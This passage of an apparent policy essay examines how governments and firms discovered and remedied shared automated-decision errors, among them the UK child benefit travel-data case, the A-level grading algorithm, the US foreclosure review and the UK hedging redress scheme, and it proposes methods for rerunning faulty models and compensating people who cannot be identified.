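The data could not prove where anyone lived. An airline might record a passenger who had cancelled the trip, and the system could miss the return of people who flew from Belfast and came home through Dublin, across the open land border. In the trial, HMRC first checked its payroll tax records for signs that a parent was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone received a letter.

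HMRC dropped that first check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced staff but used temporary workers instead, and considered the check too complicated for them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of this decision, and that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. HMRC also began searching five years of travel data instead of one.

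HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries by October and immediately suspended each family's payments. For trips to most European countries, it sent parents a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a family who had booked a holiday in Portugal in 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them about the trip two years later.

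The National Audit Office estimated that 59% of cases concerned people who were eligible or whom payroll checks later removed. If that share applies to all the enquiries, about 14,000 families were in this group. HMRC had restored 17,000 claims by January 2026, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026).

HMRC recognised the problem without these families having to win formal appeals. They phoned HMRC, and some contacted journalists. The Detail and the *Guardian* exposed the problem, and Parliament's Treasury Committee demanded an explanation. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), HMRC became aware in mid-October that dropping the payroll check had caused problems, so phone calls may have alerted it before the press did. Either way, HMRC took about two months to recognise the problem.

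At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It brought back a simpler payroll check, restored some payments automatically and let parents confirm their eligibility by phone. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that HMRC had restored more than 3,600 claims by November. HMRC finished about 76% of enquiries into eligible families by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so some families went without the benefit for months.

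HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026, or about £63 each. It cited this as a sign that the problem had caused few complaints, but parents had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress. Like totals for other remedies that people must request, this one is a poor measure of how many suffered.

The trial may have missed the Northern Irish problem because the payroll check had removed many of the people who would have revealed it. A senior HMRC official suggested instead that the trial, which covered 200,000 recipients, might have been too small. That seems less likely, because between 5,000 and 6,000 of the recipients would have lived in Northern Ireland if they were spread across the country like the general population.

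HMRC already knew from the trial that a travel record alone was weak evidence. The National Audit Office calculated that 46% of the trial's matches were either eligible claimants or removed by the payroll check. HMRC could have kept paying parents while it asked questions, and since March 2026 it has given them a month to reply before suspending payments. It also limited new cases to 50 a week at first, so that a mistake would affect dozens of families rather than thousands before staff noticed it.

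The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Fault | People affected | What individual appeals achieved | What forced recognition, and how long it took | Redress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Averaged income to estimate fortnightly earnings | About 433,000 | At least 431 rulings questioned averaging, but it continued | A test case in court; over four years | A$751m in promised refunds and a A$112m settlement; another A$475m mostly still to pay |
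| MiDAS, Michigan | Treated mismatched records and silence as fraud | About 40,000 | Most appellants won, but many missed the deadline | Lawsuits, then audits and reviews; two to three years | About $21m in early refunds and a $20m settlement |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Biased risk scores, and full repayment for small gaps in evidence | More than 40,000 recognised victims | Courts mostly upheld the repayments until October 2019 | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and MPs; about five years | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim, with larger claims continuing |
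| Child benefit, UK | Treated missing return journeys as emigration | 14,000 to 17,000 eligible families | Calls and documents restored payments | Parents' calls, journalists and MPs; about two months | Restored payments and £3,200 in compensation |

### The exam grades everyone could compare

England recognised another automated error in four days. The 2020 A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, were cancelled because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used an algorithm to fit the grades to each school's past results, so a strong student at a school with poor results could receive a lower grade than her teachers had recommended.

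Parliament's Education Committee had warned in July that Ofqual's grading algorithm might be unfair to some groups, but Ofqual used it anyway. When students received their results on Thursday 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers' assessments. Students knew the grades their teachers had predicted for their university applications, and could compare results with classmates the same morning. Ofqual also published figures showing that top grades had risen more at private schools than at comprehensive schools, partly because the algorithm relied more on teachers' grades for small classes. Students protested in the streets, and on Monday the government let them have their teachers' grades if these were higher.

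The comparison with teachers' assessments was persuasive, but it did not measure the algorithm's error, because teachers had graded generously. Top grades (A or A*) made up about 25% of results in 2019, 28% under the algorithm and 38% after the government abandoned it. Many of the downgraded students might have received the lower grade in a real exam, so the public could easily see that the algorithm treated some students unfairly, but not how many.

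### What made the errors visible

The exam grades case suggests that people notice a shared error quickly when they can check the result against something they trust and learn at once that others have the same problem. A-level students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and they got their results on the same day. These two conditions explain much of the difference between the four benefit cases, though they explain how people discovered the errors better than how long governments took to stop them.

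In the child benefit case, parents knew whether they had emigrated and needed no documents to see that HMRC was wrong. The letters mentioned travel, and thousands arrived within a few weeks, so journalists could soon connect the stories. In Michigan, by contrast, many people never saw the accusation against them, and the state took their money at different times, so few could compare their experiences.

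Dutch parents were often missing a document, so each could believe that the problem was her own paperwork, even if the penalty seemed absurdly harsh. The families at one childcare agency were an exception because they could compare their treatment and shared a lawyer. Even so, it took another five years, a newspaper campaign and a change of position by the courts before their discovery helped everyone affected.

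Robodebt only partly fits this pattern. At first, recipients had trouble checking a claim about their income several years earlier, and the debts arrived over a long period. But the fault was public by the start of 2017. That gave people no power to end it, and the government kept the scheme for almost three more years.

How much a government stood to lose by admitting the error may explain more of this delay. England already had a complete set of teachers' grades to use instead. HMRC could restore the payroll check and keep its fraud scheme, which it expected to save £366m over five years. Australia would have had to give up averaging, along with much of the A$1.7bn it had planned to save, and repay what it had collected, and the refunds grew every month it waited. An early correction is therefore easier to get, because fewer people have suffered and officials have less to lose by admitting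 the error.

Political influence probably mattered as well. Exam results affected people from every social class, and students and their families could vote against the government at the next election. Benefit recipients accused of fraud had less public sympathy. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of influence from the effect of cost, because the errors affecting the least influential groups were also the most expensive to correct.

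Some officials in Australia and the Netherlands knew about the faults long before their governments admitted them. Australian lawyers had described the problem before Robodebt started, and a Dutch government lawyer recommended compensation more than two years before the minister admitted the fault. Better monitoring would have added little to what these lawyers already knew. Requiring them to report the problem to an independent body that could suspend the debts might have helped.

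These cases can't show how many automated errors remain hidden, because nobody can study an error until someone discovers it. They may also make discovery look easier than it usually is. All four benefit systems took money from people or stopped their payments, which gave those people a strong reason to ask why. When a learned model passes over someone for a loan or a job, she loses nothing she already had and has nothing like a teacher's prediction to compare with the result.

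## Whether one correction can serve everyone affected

A government or firm that admits a shared error still has to work out what to do for each person. It can examine every case separately, which should give the right answer but may take years. Or it can apply a common formula, as the FCA's car finance scheme does, which is quicker but pays some people too much and others too little.

In the 2010s, American regulators started a large case-by-case review for mortgage borrowers, then abandoned it and sent flat payments to millions of them. British banks completed a large case-by-case review of sales in the same decade, after first excluding about a third of the sales.

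### The American foreclosure review

In 2010 several US mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments and carry out foreclosures, faced allegations that their staff had improperly signed foreclosure documents. Regulators found wider failings, and in 2011 and 2012 they ordered 16 servicers to hire consultants to look for borrowers harmed by errors in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010.

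About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible for this Independent Foreclosure Review and could ask for a review of their own case. The consultants also chose files themselves. They were to examine every file in certain high-risk groups and a sample of the others. According to the Federal Reserve, one of the two regulators in charge, they would have widened the search if a sample contained many errors.

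The work was slow because each file raised many legal and factual questions. Consultants had to check, for example, whether the servicer could prove who owned the loan, had followed state law and had charged only permissible fees. Some reported having 16,000 test questions, according to Mondaq's *GAO releases report on independent foreclosure review*.

Treasury OIG's *Safety and Soundness* (2014), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general, records that by November 2012 the consultants had received about $2bn and the borrowers nothing. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that finishing the reviews would have cost at least another $2bn. The total would have been at least $4bn for about 739,000 files, or at least $5,400 a file. From the results up to then, the regulators estimated that borrowers would receive about $1.2bn, less than a third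 of the cost of the reviews.

The two audits differ on how much the consultants had finished. GAO reports about 14% of files for most servicers, while Treasury OIG reports fewer than 400 of 654,000. Each file went through several checks, so the auditors may have counted different stages.

In 2013, 15 of the 16 servicers agreed to stop the file reviews and pay $3.9bn in cash. Most used computer records to sort their borrowers into 11 categories, and paid between $300 and $125,000 depending on the category. The first cheques went out in April 2013, three months after the main agreement. Borrowers didn't have to apply, and they cashed cheques worth nearly 91% of the money, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review Final Report* (2019). The FCA, which requires many car finance customers to reply to a letter, expects 75%.

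The regulators argued that borrowers got their money sooner this way, and got more in total, than they would have through the file reviews (Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review*). This is probably true. GAO found that $3.9bn was more than borrowers would have received even if every servicer had matched the highest error rate reported, 23.9%. But the money went to all 4.4 million borrowers, harmed or not, and the average payment was under $900. At the average error rate found so far, 6.5%, about 286,000 of them had suffered a financial loss. For most categories of error, a harmed borrower who had not requested a review got less than the file review would have paid.

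The categories also treated similar people differently. GAO gives the example of a borrower who had legal protection as a member of the armed forces and lost a home, though no one had breached that protection. One servicer put everyone with the protection in the top category, which paid $125,000. A second checked the file and would have paid $300. A third lacked reliable data and would have paid $3,000.

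Individual review had not been consistent either. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) found that complex work, overly broad guidance and limited checks between consultants had made it hard to treat similar borrowers alike. One servicer, OneWest, did finish its review, but it had only 192,000 eligible borrowers and began sending cheques in March 2014, nearly a year after the others.

### The review of hedging products

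From 2001, British banks sold small businesses interest rate hedging products, contracts that were supposed to protect them if the interest on their loans rose. When rates fell sharply in the financial crisis, many businesses ended up paying well above the market rate, and the fee for leaving the contract could be very large.

In June 2012 the FSA, then the regulator, began negotiating a voluntary redress scheme, which nine banks eventually joined. The FSA thought its evidence was too weak to compel them to take part, and many businesses were close to failing. A pilot covering 173 sales found that more than 90% had broken at least one rule.

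The banks treated the most complex products as mis-sold without examining each sale. They reviewed most other sales one by one, and outside firms approved by the regulator checked the results. Lunn (2014) reported in *£1.5bn being paid out on mis-sold IRHPs* that the exercise employed more than 3,000 people by October 2014.

According to FCA (2021), by late 2016 the banks had considered nearly 31,000 sales and fully reviewed just over 18,000. About 80% of the full reviews led to an offer, and customers had accepted about 95% of these offers. The accepted offers were worth £2.2bn, or roughly £160,000 each.

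The scheme cost the banks about £920m to run, according to the High Court's *APPG v FCA* (2025). That is about £30,000 for every sale considered, or 42p per pound of redress. The FCA expects its car finance scheme to cost about £130 per agreement, or 21p per pound of redress. Spending £30,000 on a case can be worthwhile when the customer may be owed £160,000, but not for a car loan with average redress of £829.

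The two exercises also differed in the share of people who had a good claim. A rule that presumes mis-selling will pay few people by mistake if nine in ten sales in a pilot were faulty, but nearly all of a flat payment goes to people who were not harmed if only 6.5% of borrowers lost money. A regulator should therefore have a random sample of cases examined closely before choosing a method. The FSA's pilot came after it had agreed the outline of the scheme with the banks, but before the full review began. In the United States, servicers had paid the consultants about $2bn by the time the regulators switched to flat payments.

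The main criticism of the hedging review is that it excluded "sophisticated" customers, which it did at the banks' insistence. At first, a business usually qualified as sophisticated if it met two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5m, a balance sheet above £3.26m and more than 50 employees. Later changes counted whole groups of companies together and excluded anyone whose hedging contracts covered more than £10m. A bank could also exclude a smaller customer by showing that the customer had understood the product, but larger customers could not join the scheme by proving they hadn't understood it. The test removed 10,577 sales, about 34%.

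John Swift, a senior barrister whom the FCA appointed to review the scheme, concluded in 2021 that a voluntary agreement had been reasonable and that customers inside the scheme had been treated fairly. But he called the exclusion a "serious regulatory error", which the FSA had made without proper analysis or consultation. The FCA estimated that between 11% and 33% of the excluded sales might have been mis-sold, with uncompensated losses of between £200m and £3bn. Even with individual review, the scheme needed a common rule to decide whose cases the banks would look at, and the rule it used was crude.

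### Deciding again in bulk

Automated decisions are cheaper to review case by case because a computer can repeat them. If a lender discovers that one version of its software misread part-time workers' income, it should first stop all routine deletion of data, including at its suppliers, and save the faulty version with its settings and pass mark.

Next it has to find every case that version affected, including loans offered at too high a rate as well as those refused, and cases in which an employee signed off the software's recommendation. It also has to find the decisions other organisations made using the result.

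Before correcting anything, the lender should run the old version on the original inputs and confirm that it reproduces the original decisions. If it doesn't, something is missing from the records. Once the decisions match, the lender can repair the fault, change nothing else and run the cases again. It should not use its newest model, which might differ in many other ways, because it could not then tell which changed results came from the fault. The corrected version should also apply the lending rules in force at the time of the original decisions.

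If the fault lies in the inputs, as with the outdated databases behind South Africa's grant, someone must correct them before the rerun.

People should then examine a random sample of the results, including refusals that did not change. If they check 300 unchanged refusals and find no mistakes, the error rate among the rest is probably below 1%. But 1% of 90,000 refusals is 900 people, so the lender should tell everyone in the affected group about the fault and let them appeal. It should let the original decision stand for anyone the corrected version would have treated worse, since they relied on that decision.

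Finally, the lender pays what it owes and corrects the records that the error has spread to. A wrongly refused applicant may have a mark on her credit file, and a person falsely accused of benefit fraud may have a debt with a collection agency. The lender must send corrections to everyone who received the wrong information, which requires a list of recipients. It should also remove the faulty decisions from its training data, or the next model may learn from them to refuse part-time workers.

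### Where this fails

Missing records are the most obvious obstacle. In the foreclosure settlement, one servicer's data were so poor that it could not fully categorise about 74% of its borrowers. The regulators told servicers to put such borrowers in the highest category that the data did not rule out. Like the car finance rules, this approach counts missing records against the firm, and it would suit automated decisions too. It works less well when the total payout is fixed, because a higher payment to one person leaves less for others.

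If a supplier withdraws a model that a lender rents, the lender can no longer isolate the effect of the fault, even if it has every input and every decision. It could rerun the cases on a different model, but some results would change only because the models differ. A contract could require the supplier to keep a working copy of each version with a third party for as long as customers can complain.

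Large language models may give different answers to the same application each time they are run. Suppose a lender's faulty model accepted an applicant in 20 runs out of 100, and the repaired version accepts her in 70. A single rerun would still have a 30% chance of refusing her. The lender could run each case 100 times and accept everyone who passes in more than half, but it would have to set the number of runs and the threshold beforehand. Otherwise, it could keep rerunning the model until it got the answer it preferred. For decisions that have a right answer, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, it would be better to have a person decide the cases where the model's answers vary.

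Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Two good employers might choose different people from the same shortlist, so even a corrected hiring tool cannot show who deserved the job, only who would have reached the next stage without the bias. The employer could offer those people an interview for the next suitable vacancy, which corrects the unfair process without assuming who would have been hired.

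### When nobody can say who was wronged

Suppose a lender refused 100,000 people and a random sample shows that 8,000 of them should have been accepted. Each of the 8,000 lost £1,000, so the lender owes £8m, but it deleted the records that would show whom to pay.

If the lender shares the money equally, everyone gets £80. The 8,000 people it wronged receive £640,000 in total and are each £920 short. The other £7.36m goes to people who lost nothing. If the lender instead holds the money until it can identify the 8,000, they may eventually get the full £1,000, but they will have to wait, and some will move or die. If the evidence never turns up, the lender keeps everything.

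A review may still be possible if applicants can send fresh evidence, such as old payslips. Reviewing all 100,000 files at half an hour each and £40 an hour would cost £2m and occupy about 30 people for a year. That seems worth paying to direct £8m to the right people. At the American foreclosure review's cost per file, the total would be more than $500m.

The lender may also know which applicants are more likely to have been wronged. Suppose 10,000 of the refused applicants worked part time and half of them were wronged, while only 3,000 of the other 90,000 were. Reviewing just the part-time workers would cost £200,000. If the reviewers identified all 5,000 who were wronged and the lender paid them £1,000 each, the remaining £3m would give the other 90,000 applicants about £33 each. The people wronged would then receive £5.1m of the £8m, compared with £640,000 under equal shares.

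The law has a related idea, compensation for a lost chance. Courts normally ask whether the defendant *probably* caused the claimant's loss. Each of the 100,000 has only an 8% chance of having been wronged, so if they sued separately with no other evidence, they would all lose. If 60,000 had been wronged, all 100,000 could win, and the lender would pay £100m for losses of £60m.

Paying for the lost chance avoids both results. In *Chaplin v Hicks*, an English case from 1911, an actress was one of 50 finalists competing for 12 theatre engagements, and the organiser failed to give her a proper opportunity to attend the final selection. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld her award of £100 for the lost chance. By the same reasoning, an 8% chance of £1,000 is worth £80.

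The comparison is imperfect because the actress had lost a real chance, whereas the lender's case has 8,000 definite victims whose identities are unknown. English courts usually treat questions about what happened in the past as all or nothing. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords refused to compensate him for the difference. Some American states allow patients to claim for a lost chance of survival. Compensation for a lost chance fits a job applicant better, because if screening software had let her through, the employer would still have had to choose her. It also fits an applicant whose result depended on which run of a language model she got.

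Regulators have more freedom than courts to compensate people for harm that may not have happened. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Opportunities Exist to Enhance the Board's Oversight of Future Complex Enforcement Actions* (2014) describes the American foreclosure payments as "based on possible harm". Servicers could not ask borrowers to give up their legal claims in return, so a borrower who had lost much more than the payment could accept it and still sue.

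In the example, this would mean paying everyone £80 now and another £920 to anyone who later proves they were wronged. If all 8,000 did so, the lender would pay £15.36m, almost twice the total loss. That is harsh, but the lender could have avoided it by keeping its records.

### Harms that money does not undo

A formula works best when people have lost the same kind of thing and money can replace it. A landlord who has since let a flat to someone else cannot give it back to the tenant who lost it. A filled job or a missed course of treatment may also be impossible to restore. The FCA acknowledged that even among hedging customers who eventually received redress, some had suffered anxiety as well as financial loss.

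The best remedy is often to stop the harm before calculating anything. During the hedging review, the banks agreed in most circumstances not to foreclose on a customer or worsen the terms of an existing loan without notice or consent. A benefits agency that finds a fault could likewise suspend debt collection and restore payments that same week, then work out the arrears later. It should reopen cases in order of urgency rather than by date, starting with people who face eviction or are waiting for medical care.

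Remedies other than money should also be checked to see whether they add to what is already being done. The foreclosure settlement included $6bn of help to prevent further foreclosures, such as changes to loan terms, but most servicers that GAO interviewed expected to meet their obligation with the help they were already giving. This help was also meant for borrowers in difficulty at the time, so it did little for people who had already lost their homes.

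When harms vary widely, a common payment can cover what everyone lost, and individual claims can cover the rest. The FCA's *IRHP* (2016) explains that hedging customers received 8% simple interest a year for being without their money, and could claim separately if they had lost more. By October 2014, these consequential losses accounted for more than £300m of the £1.5bn in redress that Lunn reported. The FCA dropped a similar option from the car finance scheme to keep it simple. That choice is easier to defend for car loans than it would be for decisions about housing or care.

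Individual claims favour people with good records and professional help. A deployer could reduce this advantage by setting fixed payments for common serious harms, such as an eviction within six months of a wrongly stopped benefit, and accepting a court notice or hospital letter as proof. The payments would only roughly match each person's loss, but a family would not have to hire an expert to put a value on losing its home.

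### Who may reopen a correction

A correction can also be wrong. In the foreclosure settlement, about 96,000 cheques were for too little. The paying agent sent extra cheques worth $45m the next month, without anyone having to complain about the original amount. American Banker's *Cummings requests oversight hearing on foreclosure review* notes that some other cheques bounced. Errors like these are easy to fix because everyone agrees on what the payment should have been.

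In the hedging scheme, people disagreed about the rule. After Swift's report, the FCA refused to seek redress for the excluded customers. It maintained that the exclusion had been reasonable, and argued that reopening the matter would make firms less willing to agree to voluntary schemes. A group of parliamentarians challenged the refusal, but the High Court rejected the challenge in March 2025, holding that the FCA could rationally disagree with its own independent reviewer. The judge gave considerable weight to the passage of time, since customers would have had to recall sales from one or two decades earlier.

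Excluded customers could still complain to their bank or sue. They made 668 complaints, of which banks upheld an average of 11%, and received £20m in cash and other benefits. They also brought 193 lawsuits, and 63% of these led to a payment, for a total of about £278m. The figures suggest that the right to sue was of little use to many customers without the money for a lawyer. They don't show that the banks handled complaints unfairly, because people with larger and stronger claims were more likely to sue.

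Customers in the scheme had no independent appeal. The outside firms could challenge a bank's decision but not override it. According to a report by the Complaints Commissioner (2023), one customer who was unhappy with his redress tried to take the facts to the FCA, which told him it did not review individual cases. The FCA now accepts that redress schemes should generally include an independent appeal.

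The case for finality is that firms will pay sooner, and perhaps more, if they know the matter will end. People who have received compensation also need to know they can keep it. However, the hedging banks had helped write the rule that excluded a third of the sales, so finality protected them from the consequences of a term they had asked for.

The argument that evidence fades over time is much weaker for automated decisions if the deployer has kept its records. The time limit for reopening a correction should therefore depend on how long usable records survive, and a deployer should not be able to shorten the limit by deleting records.

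Who should reopen a case also depends on the mistake. The deployer should correct arithmetic and data errors and pay the difference automatically, even to people who accepted an earlier sum as final. An ombudsman or tribunal should hear from anyone who says the correction got their case wrong. If the formula or the test for who qualifies is wrong, the regulator or a court should reopen the case for the whole group, because people the test excluded may never have received a decision to appeal.
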